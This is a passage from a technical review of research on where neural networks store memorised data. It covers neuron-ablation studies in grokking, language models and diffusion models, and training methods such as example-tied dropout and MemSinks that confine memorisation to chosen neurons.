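Filtering has limits as a way of separating rule from memory. It splits the weights but not the network's output, because ReLU is nonlinear, so the outputs of the two halves don't add up to the original output. It also works only if the experimenter knows what form the rule takes. When Liu and Lu kept the 20 strongest frequencies in the final layer of a transformer, the separation was only partial. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100 to 36.8 percent, and test accuracy rose from 76.8 to 87.8 percent.

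### Sorting whole neurons

Liu and Lu also tried to divide the neurons themselves into two groups, using either the inverse participation ratio of the output weights or a score that doesn't assume waves:

strength = largest output weight × φ(largest first-number weight + largest second-number weight)

Here φ is the activation function, and "largest" ignores the sign. The score estimates the most that a neuron could ever contribute to the output. The sorting then works as follows:

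1. Rank all the neurons from highest to lowest score.
2. Keep only the top neuron, then the top two, and so on, testing each group on sums held out from training. The group with the best accuracy becomes the rule group.
3. Starting from the bottom of the ranking, add neurons until they alone give the mislabelled sums their wrong labels with a chosen accuracy. These become the memory group.

In wide enough networks, the two groups had no neurons in common. The rule and the memorised errors may still share neurons, because each group is only a sustaining set and neurons outside it may contribute too. The memory group may also be small partly because its test switches off the opposing rule neurons.

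Test accuracy gives a better idea of how much the groups share. Keeping only the rule group improved accuracy, especially when few labels were wrong, but by much less than filtering the whole network did. When Liu and Lu also filtered the rule group, accuracy rose further but was still well below that of the filtered whole network, so the neurons left out of the rule group must have carried a good deal of the rule. They conclude that the rule is spread across the network and mixed with memorised errors, and they suspect that a full separation would have to be built in during training.

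Doshi and colleagues' networks seem to separate the rule and the errors more cleanly into different neurons. They were trained with fewer wrong labels, used a different activation function, and were nearly perfect on the test sums before any removals. Both Liu and Lu and Swaroop found that networks trained with more wrong labels have fewer neurons close to a single wave. Perhaps a network can store a few errors in neurons it doesn't need for the rule, but has to use the neurons that compute the rule when there are many errors. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

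### Small changes to neurons that compute the rule

Du and colleagues found similar sharing in their language model for ordinary addition. This model learned the rule before it memorised the errors, the reverse of the order in grokking. By step 4,000 it gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never been shown those answers, and it started to memorise the wrong ones only after step 5,000.

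The researchers could therefore compare the same neurons before and after memorisation. Each neuron's responses to different sums looked largely unchanged, apart from small irregularities. Du and colleagues then ran the finished model with one layer's neuron activations replaced by those from the earlier version. In the higher layers, this greatly weakened the memorised answers but only slightly affected answers to new sums. The model had stored its errors partly as small adjustments to neurons it was already using for addition.

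A count of neurons can't describe this kind of sharing well. If a neuron's activation on one sum falls from 2 to 1.8 when the model memorises an error, most of that activation still comes from the rule. Setting the neuron to zero removes both the rule's contribution and the change due to memorisation.

### A sparse network that replaces a dense one

Merrill and colleagues studied grokking on another task, with no wrong labels. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, all either 1 or −1. The answer is the product of three of them, and the network has to learn which three. The network had 1,000 hidden neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples.

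At each stage of training, the researchers removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights and looked for the smallest group that still gave the full network's answer on every input they tested. This group was large while the network was only fitting its training data, and it shrank by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped. In five runs, the final groups had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

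Until shortly before the jump, these few neurons had weights about as large on average as those of the other neurons. Then their weights grew quickly while the rest shrank. After the jump, these few neurons reproduced the network's answers by themselves, while the other neurons reproduced them less and less accurately. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one.

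He and colleagues give a different account of grokking in modular addition. In their network, several frequencies grew inside each neuron during memorisation, and weight decay later removed all but the strongest. The change happened within neurons, and no small group took over from the rest. The tasks may explain the difference, since a few neurons can compute a product of three signs, while modular addition needs many frequencies.

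In both cases, the memorised answers were correct, so once the network had learned the rule, it could discard them without losing accuracy. A network that has to fit wrong labels can't discard what it memorised in this way, so these experiments are better evidence about how a rule emerges than about where errors are stored.

### Small parts and low flip counts

In Merrill and colleagues' networks, the part that generalises is smaller than the part that memorises. This is consistent with the low flip counts of mislabelled images, because many memorised answers can together take up a large part of a network even if each one is easy to break.

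Suppose a network has 100 neurons. Twenty compute a rule, and each adds 1 to the margin of every clean answer. The other 80 store wrong labels. Each wrong label has its own set of ten among those 80, which each add 3 to its margin, while all 20 rule neurons reduce it.

| | Clean answer | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the part that produces such answers | 20 | 80 |
| Support for one answer | 20 × 1 = 20 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
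| Opposition | 0.5 | 20 |
| Margin | 19.5 | 10 |
| Removals needed to flip it | 20 | 4 |

The memorising part is four times as large, but each memorised answer flips after a fifth as many removals.

A network that has learned a rule can also have low flip counts. Merrill and colleagues suspect that their eight-neuron groups have one neuron for each of the eight patterns that three signs can form. In a network built exactly this way, only one neuron is active on any input. Removing that one neuron reduces the output to zero and so erases the answer, even though the network has memorised nothing and follows the rule on all 2⁴⁰ possible inputs.

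## Do small sets of neurons hold memorised text and images?

The counts so far are for single answers, such as a class, a sum or the next word. Language models and image generators can also reproduce long passages and whole pictures from their training data, including private contact details and copyrighted images. These outputs have no single rival answer for the model to switch to, so researchers ablate neurons until the model fails to reproduce the original. They have to decide how different the output must be to count as a failure.

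That threshold can change the count a great deal. Suppose a passage has 48 tokens, and ablating a separate set of five neurons makes each one wrong. Ablating five neurons is enough to prevent an exact copy, but getting half the tokens wrong takes 120. If all 48 tokens depend on the same five neurons, ablating those five is enough for either.

Errors can also spread, because a language model predicts each token from the text it has already generated, so one wrong word may change the rest of the passage. To measure each token separately, researchers can use teacher forcing, in which they give the model the correct preceding text and have it predict only the next token.

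### Planting a memory and looking for it

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested five methods of finding the feed-forward neurons behind a memorised text. Nobody knows where a model has stored a text it memorised in ordinary training, so in the first of their two benchmarks they planted the memory themselves:

1. Take a sentence defining something that became well known in 2021, after the collection of the models' training data. One of the 156 sentences describes the Gamma variant of the coronavirus.
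2. Choose 1 percent or 0.1 percent of the model's feed-forward neurons at random.
3. Train only the output weights of those neurons until the model has memorised the sentence.
4. Give each method the altered model and the sentence, and measure what share of the chosen neurons it finds.

Two of the methods are familiar from earlier sections: ablating neurons one at a time, and integrated gradients. A third multiplies the size of each neuron's activation by the size of its output weights. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks. They give every neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, which scales its activation, and they adjust all the mask values together. Slimming minimises

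loss on the memorised text + λ × sum of the mask values

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small values. A neuron keeps a high value only if it helps the model recall the text. Slimming tends to leave most neurons partly on, which doesn't match a test that switches them fully on or off. Hard Concrete pushes the values towards 0 or 1.

Chang and colleagues planted the sentence in 0.1 percent of the neurons, and each method could name 0.5 percent. The table gives the percentage of planted neurons that each method found. The last column shows how long each method takes for one memorised text on the largest model.

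| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 68.0 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 1 minute |
| Slimming | 69.5 | 73.9 | 71.0 | 12 seconds |
| One-at-a-time ablation | 31.9 | 26.6 | not run | 8.5 hours |
| Integrated gradients | 29.7 | 30.2 | 39.6 | 43 minutes |
| Activation size | 30.6 | 52.5 | 59.5 | 0.3 seconds |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

The researchers rank Hard Concrete first, Slimming second and activation size last. The two mask methods are clearly ahead, but the order of the rest is less certain because activation size did better than integrated gradients on both Pythia models here.

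A method that misses some of the neurons where a memory was planted may not be wrong, because the model might not need all the neurons it was allowed to use. The benchmark shows that some methods can find a memory that researchers have confined to a small set of neurons, but it can't show whether natural memories occupy such a set.

### Ablating the neurons behind real memories

For the second benchmark, Chang and colleagues collected texts that the models had memorised in ordinary training. They gave each Pythia model 32 tokens of a text and tested it on the next 48. A text qualified if the model got at least 90 percent of those 48 tokens right with teacher forcing, and if its unaided continuation was within 20 single-character edits of the original. This gave 505 texts for each Pythia model. They found 105 for GPT-2 XL, largely by trying likely candidates such as famous poems, software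 licences and the digits of pi.

They then zeroed the highest-scoring 0.5 percent of neurons in every layer except the first. On Pythia 6.9B, accuracy with teacher forcing fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Method | On the chosen text | On the other memorised texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activation size | 26.8 | 8.1 |
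| Random choice | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All four methods found neurons that matter much more to the chosen text than random neurons do. But the methods that erased most of the chosen text also did the most damage to other texts.

GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, so ablating half a percent of them removed about 1,500. Ablating the neurons selected by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy on the text from about 99 percent to about 42 percent. Removing about 300 lowered it by 35 points. Chang and colleagues fixed the number of neurons in advance instead of searching for the smallest sufficient set, so these numbers are not flip counts.

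It is also hard to say how much of the memory was left at 42 percent accuracy, because a language model that had never seen the passage would still guess many of its words from grammar and context. The mask methods may also be poorly suited to this test. They search for a few neurons that are enough to recall the text, so their result is closer to a sustaining set, and the rest of the network may still recall some of the text without those neurons.

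Ablating the neurons for one postal address in GPT-2 XL also hurt the recall of other addresses, and there was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods also couldn't separate the neurons for the order of the zodiac signs from those for the order of the planets. Chang and colleagues suggest that the methods may be too crude to find the neurons specific to one text, or that the model may use the same neurons for related texts. Some web pages quote several poems and books together, so the model may have learned them together.

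The memorised text wasn't confined to one layer either. The researchers used integrated gradients to choose about 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL to ablate. Ablating neurons spread over 47 layers erased much more of the text than ablating the same number in any one layer, except the bottom layer, where ablation also badly damaged the other memorised texts.

### Memories that use general abilities

Du and colleagues' experiments suggest why a memory might share neurons with other things a model does. Besides the addition model described earlier, they trained a small language model on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", with 5 percent of the training answers wrong. The model has to work out who Adam's mentor is to answer a new question like this, but it could skip that step for a memorised wrong answer and link the question directly to the answer.

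They tested this by removing the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, one layer at a time. At each layer, they trained simple classifiers to identify the mentor and deleted the directions the classifiers relied on, until the classifiers were right less than 10 percent of the time. The model then became much worse at giving the memorised wrong answers, and its ability to answer new questions correctly fell even more. So the model's recall of the memorised answers depended partly on working out who the mentor was, even though memorising them didn't require that step.

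Du and colleagues also disabled the attention heads that bring in Adam's name or one of the two relations. Each time, this harmed correct answers badly and memorised answers less. They conclude that a memorised answer draws on many pieces of the question and of the reasoning, and that no single piece is essential. The adjustments that stored errors in the addition model were mainly in its higher layers. In the lower layers, even replacing the neurons' activations with those from a different sum did little harm.

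These models have four or eight layers and memorise a single name or number, so the findings may not apply to long passages in large models. Still, the findings make the second of Chang and colleagues' explanations more plausible.

A model may need to store very little of some passages to reproduce them. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) studied 64-token texts whose second half Pythia models produce exactly when given the first half. They call such a text *guessed* if the first half determines at least about half of the tokens in the second, for example by setting up a repeating pattern, and *recalled* otherwise.

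To check that this division reflects a difference inside the model, they trained small classifiers to tell guessed, recalled and non-memorised texts apart using only attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Even on the category it handled worst, this scheme scored 89.0 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. An older scheme with four categories scored 64.7. Having fewer categories makes the task easier, but a large gap remains after adjusting for this. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfection is 100, the scores are about 84 and 53.

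The clues that identified guessed texts were mostly in the lower layers, while those for recalled texts were mostly in the last few, where tokens attended to the ones just before them. Dentan and colleagues didn't ablate anything or examine feed-forward neurons, so the model may not depend on those layers to reproduce the texts. The distinction between guessed and recalled texts still matters for counting neurons, because an ablation that stops a model from completing a guessed text may have damaged a general ability to continue patterns. Chang and colleagues excluded the most repetitive texts but didn't otherwise separate the two kinds.

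### A median of four neurons for a copied picture

The lowest counts come from image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. The model turns the text prompt into lists of numbers called a text embedding, and cross-attention layers pass information from the embedding into the picture as it forms. For most prompts, different starting noise leads to different pictures, but when a prompt is memorised, the model keeps producing the same training image.

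In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) use this difference to test whether a prompt is still memorised. They run only the first denoising step from ten random starts, subtract the starting noise from each result, and measure how similar the remainders are to each other. A prompt no longer counts as memorised when even the most similar pair scores below 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary prompts.

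Their method, NeMo, searches the value layers in the first half of the network's cross-attention. These layers compute the content that attention passes on. The search has a selection stage (steps 1 to 3) and a refinement stage (steps 4 and 5):

1. For each neuron, compute z = (activation on this prompt − average activation on ordinary prompts) / standard deviation. A neuron that averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has z = 6 if its activation on this prompt is 1.1.
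2. Zero every neuron whose z is above 5 or below −5.
3. If the prompt still counts as memorised, lower the cutoff by 0.25, also zero the most active neuron in each layer, and test again. Each further round lowers the cutoff again and takes one more of the most active neurons per layer.
4. Once the prompt passes, switch the zeroed neurons back on one layer at a time. If the prompt still passes without a layer's neurons being zeroed, leave them on.
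5. Do the same with each remaining neuron.

They applied it to 500 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used image generator. A *verbatim* prompt makes the model copy the whole training image almost exactly, while a *template* prompt makes it copy the composition but vary some details, such as the pattern on a phone case.

| | Verbatim prompts | Template prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Median neurons after selection | 26.5 | 674.5 |
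| Median neurons after refinement | 4 | 21 |
| Prompts that need five or fewer | about two thirds | about 30% |

For 28 of the verbatim prompts, zeroing a single neuron was enough. Across the verbatim prompts, the median similarity to the training image fell from 0.83 to 0.09, and the new pictures still matched their prompts. Zeroing the same number of random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Refinement tests each neuron only once, in a fixed order, so even these small neuron counts are upper bounds.

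NeMo found no neurons for most of a further 500 ordinary prompts, but this supports the method less than Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest. The threshold is above the average score for ordinary prompts, so most of them pass before the search has zeroed any neurons.

A single activation can't contain a picture, so the picture's details must come from elsewhere. Hintersdorf and colleagues also say that the neurons they find trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out. Two neurons in the first value layer, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, together account for 17 percent of the verbatim prompts. Each works more like a switch for many memorised pictures than a place where the network stores one of them.

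### Reaching the same picture another way

If the neurons are only a switch, there might be other ways to produce the picture. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, who include most of the researchers behind NeMo, looked for these alternatives in *Finding Dori* (2026). They removed the neurons NeMo had found, then used gradients to adjust the text embedding in small steps until the damaged model produced the training image. They also tested this method, which they call DoRI, against Wanda, which removes individual weights instead of neurons.

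The table covers verbatim prompts and gives the percentage of images that the model copied in at least one of ten attempts.

| Removed from the model | With the original prompt | With an adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons found by NeMo | 20 | 99 |
| Weights found by Wanda | 0 | 72 |

Even with the original prompt, the model reproduced a fifth of the images after NeMo's ablation. NeMo's own test is based on the first denoising step, while this one is based on finished images and counts an image as reproduced after a single successful copy, so the result here also depends on the choice of threshold.

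Adjusting an embedding could put a picture into it instead of finding the picture in the network, because the embedding contains 59,136 numbers and the model's compressed version of a picture has only 16,384. Kowalczuk and colleagues confirmed that this can happen. With 1,000 adjustment steps, they could make the model produce any photograph they tried, so they stopped at 50. Memorised images usually needed about ten steps, and photographs the model had not memorised needed roughly 500. Within 50 steps, at most 2 percent of non-memorised images appeared. After NeMo's ablation, a single step brought back 73 percent of the memorised images, which is strong evidence that the ablated network still contained most of what it needed to produce them.

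The researchers then started from 100 random embeddings and adjusted each one to produce the same memorised image. All 100 succeeded, and the resulting embeddings were no closer together than the random ones. The activations they caused differed from one another about as much as those for 100 different memorised images. This is partly expected in the value layers, because they compute weighted sums of the embedding, but activations in the rest of the network varied similarly.

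NeMo's search chose different neurons for these embeddings, even when the picture was the same. In the first value layer, where most of the chosen neurons are, two selections for the same picture typically shared about 60 percent of the neurons that appeared in either. Selections for different pictures overlapped about as much. Removing the neurons for one embedding, then finding a new embedding that worked and removing its neurons too, also did not help. Blocking one set left others that could produce the same output, as with the alternative flipping sets in language models.

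Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation in these models isn't local. Their evidence rules out a small set of value neurons that every copy depends on. It is less decisive about the rest of the network, because they compared activations only at the first denoising step. Copies produced in different ways could still depend on a common set of neurons at later steps.

### A few attention heads

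Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, argued for localisation, but in larger units than single neurons. Diffusion models usually run each step twice, once with the prompt and once without it. For every cross-attention head, the researchers compared the two patterns of attention:

score = 1 − cosine similarity of the two patterns

The score is 0 if the prompt doesn't affect where the head attends. A few heads in the first four cross-attention layers scored much higher than the others on memorised prompts, while the scores were more even on ordinary prompts.

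Zeroing the three highest-scoring heads in each of these four layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4 reduced average similarity to the training images from 0.51 to 0.16. Suppressing the three lowest-scoring heads changed almost nothing, and suppressing three random heads had a moderate effect.

These heads contain 61 percent of the neurons that NeMo finds, and 77 percent of those in the first four layers. Each layer has eight heads, so three chosen at random from a layer would contain about 38 percent of its neurons. The two methods agree much more than chance would explain. But the twelve heads contain far more neurons than NeMo's median of four.

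The title also claims more than the layer tests support. In these tests Lian and colleagues used a gentler intervention, which removes only the part of a head's output that lies along the change the prompt causes:

| Layers treated | Similarity to the training image | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| First four | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Other twelve | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| All sixteen | 0.07 | 0.17 |

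Treating only the other twelve layers also prevented much of the copying, though the pictures then matched their prompts less well. If a prompt has no effect on the output, the model won't copy the picture the prompt refers to, so some of the drop in copying may have little to do with memory. The first four layers are the best place to interrupt the copying, but the network may not store the pictures there. Lian and colleagues tested the heads with memorised prompts, not with adjusted embeddings like those that defeated NeMo.

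### Suppressing, locating and removing a memory

The claim that removing a few neurons can suppress a memorised output is well supported for images when the model gets the original prompt. It may also hold for other prompts a user could type, since Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for wordings that would bring the pictures back after pruning and found none. Their adjusted embeddings don't correspond to any text, and using them requires full access to the model. The evidence is weaker for long passages of text, since GPT-2 XL still got about 40% of the tokens right after about 1,500 neurons were removed.

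The evidence doesn't show that these neurons are the unique location of a memory. Language models also use them for related texts, and in image generators the search finds different neurons when a different embedding produces the same picture.

Removing a memory took a much larger change. Kowalczuk and colleagues retrained all the weights of Stable Diffusion v1.4 to produce similar but different pictures when given adjusted embeddings that had triggered the copies. After five passes through the data, new adjusted embeddings recovered only 2 percent of the images, and picture quality was no worse. Training a small set of added weights instead didn't work. They infer that removal has to involve the whole model, but retraining every weight doesn't show that every weight held part of the memory. Changing a smaller group of weights might have been enough if the researchers had known which ones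 to change.

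## Can training confine memorisation to chosen neurons?

If researchers remove neurons from an ordinary trained network and a memorised answer survives, or many other answers change, they may have picked the wrong neurons. Or the memory may share its neurons with general patterns, so that no choice would have worked. If a training method assigns memorisation to neurons chosen in advance, the first explanation is ruled out, and switching those neurons off tests whether memorisation can be separated from generalisation at all.

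### Example-tied dropout

Maini and colleagues designed such a method after finding that mislabelled images flip after few removals. They call it example-tied dropout:

1. In each layer, set aside a fixed share of the neurons (or channels) to stay on for every example. These are the generalisation neurons.
2. Give each training example its own small selection of the remaining neurons, called memorisation neurons, and never change that selection.
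3. When an example comes up in training, run the network with the generalisation neurons and that example's selection on, and the rest off.
4. After training, switch off all the memorisation neurons.

Every image updates the generalisation neurons, so a feature that helps with many images can build up there. The quirks of a single image can build up in the neurons selected for it, because far fewer images update those neurons.

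The researchers trained a ResNet-9 this way on three datasets with 10 percent of the labels wrong. The table shows accuracy before and after they switched off the memorisation neurons.

| Dataset | Clean training images | Mislabelled images given their wrong label | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
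| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

A network that had never seen the wrong labels would still produce some of them by accident. On CIFAR-10, the final network gets 17.3 percent of new images wrong. If a network with that error rate spread its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would match a randomly chosen wrong label about 1.9 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 0.1 percent for MNIST and 1.2 percent for SVHN. The measured figures are barely higher, so almost none of the memorised errors remained.

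The network kept more of what it had memorised about clean images. On CIFAR-10, the gap between accuracy on clean training images and on new ones narrowed from 20.6 to 8.1 points, so the generalisation neurons probably still held some information specific to the training images. Most of the clean images that the network stopped classifying correctly were ambiguous, one of a kind, or wrongly labelled in the original dataset. Forgetting the one-of-a-kind images could lower accuracy on similar new ones, since Feldman argues that memorising a rare example can help with new examples like it.

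Having fewer active neurons doesn't explain the result. Maini and colleagues also trained a network with ordinary dropout and a sparse network, matching the share of the network in use. Neither method reserves neurons for particular images, and the two networks still gave 99.5 and 99.8 percent of the mislabelled images their wrong labels, respectively.

The separation depends somewhat on the share of neurons that stay on for every image. With the larger of two sizes for each image's own selection of neurons, raising that share from 10 to 60 percent increased accuracy on clean images from 86.9 to 95.0 percent. It also increased the proportion of mislabelled images to which the network gave their wrong label, from 2.8 to 6.9 percent.

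### Errors that follow a pattern

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) tested example-tied dropout on other kinds of error. In one experiment they gave images random wrong labels. In another they added the same small visual pattern, a poison trigger, to various images and labelled them all as one class. Example-tied dropout worked well on the random errors but had almost no effect on the trigger.

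The trigger appears in many images and predicts their label, so the generalisation neurons learn it as they would any real feature. The method therefore separates what many examples share from what is peculiar to a few, regardless of whether either is correct.

Their results also show how much of the benefit comes from ending up with a smaller network. These figures are averages over random errors, poison triggers and labels swapped between two classes, with 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images in each case:

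| Network | Corrupted images given their true label | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Full size, ordinary training | 15.2% | 90.9% |
| Half size, ordinary training | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Example-tied dropout, half remaining | 57.0% | 88.0% |

Shrinking the network helped, and example-tied dropout helped about as much again but lowered accuracy on new images by nearly two points. Schoepf and colleagues attribute this drop to the mismatch between the network used in training, which has memorisation neurons, and the one left after they are removed. On a vision transformer trained on SVHN, the method made hardly any difference (59.9 percent against 59.4), and that network memorised fewer random errors even without it.

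The rise from 79.3 to 82.7 percent on CIFAR-10 comes from comparing one specially trained network with and without its memorisation neurons, so it doesn't show that the method beats ordinary training on new images.

### FairDropout

Memorising training examples from minority groups may do little to help a network predict new examples from those groups. Nanfack and Belilovsky found that predictions for blond men in CelebA flip early, and they adapted example-tied dropout to this problem. Their version, FairDropout, gives every example the same number of memorisation neurons and doesn't need to know which group an example belongs to. In a large network, they usually apply it at one point instead of after every layer.

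In a first test on CelebA, they kept a fifth of the channels at that point switched on for all images. Accuracy on the worst group of new images levelled off at around 45 percent with the memorisation neurons on and around 80 percent with them off. They then compared FairDropout with other methods on five datasets, measuring accuracy on the worst group. One of the other methods, DFR, retrains only the final classifier on a balanced set of examples.

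| Dataset and task | Ordinary training | FairDropout | DFR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: blond or not | 69.1% | 75.6% | 73.7% | 77.6% |
| MetaShift: cats or dogs | 82.1% | 85.9% | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| Waterbirds: waterbird or landbird | 57.6% | 77.8% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | 66.4% | 70.3% | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR: healthy chest X-ray or not | 68.6% | 70.6% | 67.1% | 70.3% |

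FairDropout beat ordinary training on all five, but its gain on CelebA was 6.5 points, compared with 35 in the first test. With a small selection for each image, raising the share of neurons that are always on from 20 to 50 percent cut accuracy on CelebA from 71.7 to 56.1 percent, which is worse than ordinary training.

These results are also weaker evidence of separation than those on wrong labels. The comparison doesn't include a network that is simply narrower at the same point, so part of the gain could come from having fewer channels. Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge that they only assume the generalisation neurons memorise less.

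### Why separate updates are not enough

A stricter approach is to control which weights each example can change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) runs the whole network as usual but blocks part of the backward pass, so that chosen data updates only chosen neurons. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) tried this on memorised text, training a 344-million-parameter language model on 20,000 short stories shown once and 100 shown 128 times. The repeated stories could update only the neurons set aside for memorisation in the feed-forward blocks, and the other stories could update only the rest.

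Even with every neuron on, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model. The researchers infer that a network needs some neurons that learn from all the data. Switching off the memorisation neurons made predictions even worse, and this damage grew as training went on.

The damage occurs because the memorisation neurons were active while the other neurons learned, so the others adjusted to their output. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation. It happened even though the ordinary stories never updated the memorisation neurons.

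In a simple example, a network has one general neuron and one memorisation neuron. Both have an activation of 1 on ordinary text, so the output is the sum of their weights. The correct output is 10. Learning a repeated passage has set the memorisation neuron's weight to 3. Training on ordinary text can change only the general neuron's weight, which starts at 0, and each step halves the remaining error.

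| Steps on ordinary text | General neuron's weight | Output with both neurons | Output after removing the memorisation neuron | Output if the network had never seen the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 8.25 | 5.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.13 | 9.13 | 6.13 | 8.75 |
| Many | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 |

The general neuron learns to supply only the missing 7. Removing the other neuron then leaves the output 3 too low, even though training on the memorised passage never updated the general neuron.

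Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer linear network in which only the output weights learn. If the activations for different examples overlap, removing the memorisation neurons can't give back the network that would have resulted from never seeing the memorised example. The difference is at least proportional to

Nγ(1 − γ)^N

where N is the number of training steps since the memorised example and γ is the learning rate. They take this to mean that co-adaptation increases with training. The bound itself rises only until N is about 1/γ and then falls towards zero, so it guarantees a difference but not one that keeps growing. In the two-neuron example the difference grows and then levels off at 3.

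One remedy is to repair the network after the removal with a very small amount of further training on the data it should keep, as Cloud and colleagues do.

### Memorization sinks

Ghosal and colleagues instead adapted example-tied dropout to language models. In their method, MemSinks, each text has an identification number, which in the larger experiments is derived from the text's own tokens. In each feed-forward block, 70 percent of the neurons are shared and always on. The rest are memorisation neurons, and the text's number determines which 30 percent of them are also on, so the same ones are on each time the text appears. Every text updates all the neurons that are on, so the shared neurons can learn from repeated texts too. After training, the researchers switch off all the memorisation neurons.

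Each memorisation neuron is off for most texts, so the shared neurons can't depend on it. If the memorisation neuron in the example kept its weight of 3 but were on for only 30 percent of ordinary text, a weight of 9.1 on the general neuron would minimise the average squared error. Removing the memorisation neuron would then leave the output 0.9 too low instead of 3.

The shared neurons also learn from the repeated texts, so they could still memorise them. Ghosal and colleagues argue that training on other texts keeps overwriting these memories, while the neurons selected for a particular text change less between its repeats. To check this, they trained a model with one story repeated every 40 steps. An ordinary model kept partly forgetting and relearning the story. With MemSinks, the model's loss on the story fluctuated less and stayed lower. Once the neurons selected for a story predict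 it well, little error remains to make the shared neurons memorise it.

On the 100 repeated stories, an ordinary model's loss fell close to zero. A model trained with MemSinks, with its pool switched off, had about 66 percent of the loss of a model that hadn't memorised them. It predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary model did, and better than a model that never saw the repeated stories.

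The larger tests used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly general text. The researchers mixed in repeated copies of 5,000 short stories. Switching off the pool closed at least half of the gap between loss on those stories and loss on new ones, and the models predicted new stories at least as well as models that saw each story only once.

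So the shared neurons kept a good part of the memorised text, whereas example-tied dropout erased nearly all the wrong labels. The difference fits what Schoepf and colleagues found about patterned errors. A random wrong label has nothing in common with other examples, but a story is made of phrases and plots that occur elsewhere, so the shared neurons are likely to learn much of it.

MemSinks also needs to recognise repeats. It still worked when 10 percent of the repeats had the wrong number, but much less well at 50 percent. The researchers haven't tested whether someone who tried to extract the stories could still do so.

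The experimenters choose how many neurons each text gets, so the method doesn't show how few a memory requires. In the 344-million-parameter model, each text gets about 370 neurons in each of 24 layers, or nearly 9,000 in total, and shares each of them with thousands of other texts.

### Separating whole topics

Later work confines a whole topic, rather than single memorised texts, to chosen parts of a network. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and directed biology articles to 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward block and one of 32 attention heads. To prevent co-adaptation, they switched these parts off while training on some of the other articles. The finished model was slightly worse on general topics, about as if it had received 5 percent less training.

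They also tested how quickly the model could relearn biology after they removed those parts. It needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model, as many as a model trained without articles on biology or related sciences. After a conventional unlearning method, a model needed only 13 million. This is good evidence that the rest of the network held little of the removed knowledge. MemSinks hasn't yet been tested this way.

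In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each topic its own small module and sometimes switch on a random module during general training, so that the core learns to work with or without it. On children's stories, the core did as well on general topics as an ordinary model that had completed 94 percent of its training. The figure for models trained without the unwanted topics was 96 percent, so the modules themselves reduced general performance only slightly. In tests with up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module still gave results close to those of leaving the topic out of training.

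### Ordinary training on the same data

These methods show that training can separate the neurons that memorise from the rest, but networks trained in the usual way may not have this separation. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by training an ordinary model on the same repeated stories, then using Hard Concrete and integrated gradients to look for the neurons responsible for memorising them. Both methods removed the stories only partly, and damaged the model's other predictions more than they did when the memorised text was a string of random tokens. Integrated gradients removed the random strings very effectively. For the same amount of damage, MemSinks removed more of the stories than either method.

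Their explanation is that an ordinary model memorises natural text by reusing features it needs for language in general. They prove that training favours this kind of solution in a simple linear network, though only under restrictive assumptions. The experiment is less conclusive, because a better search might have found neurons that could be removed without harming the model's other abilities. Some ordinary networks, such as the modular addition networks of Doshi and colleagues, do use separate neurons for memorising and generalising. But the answers those networks memorised were random errors, which have less in common with the rule than a memorised story has with other stories.
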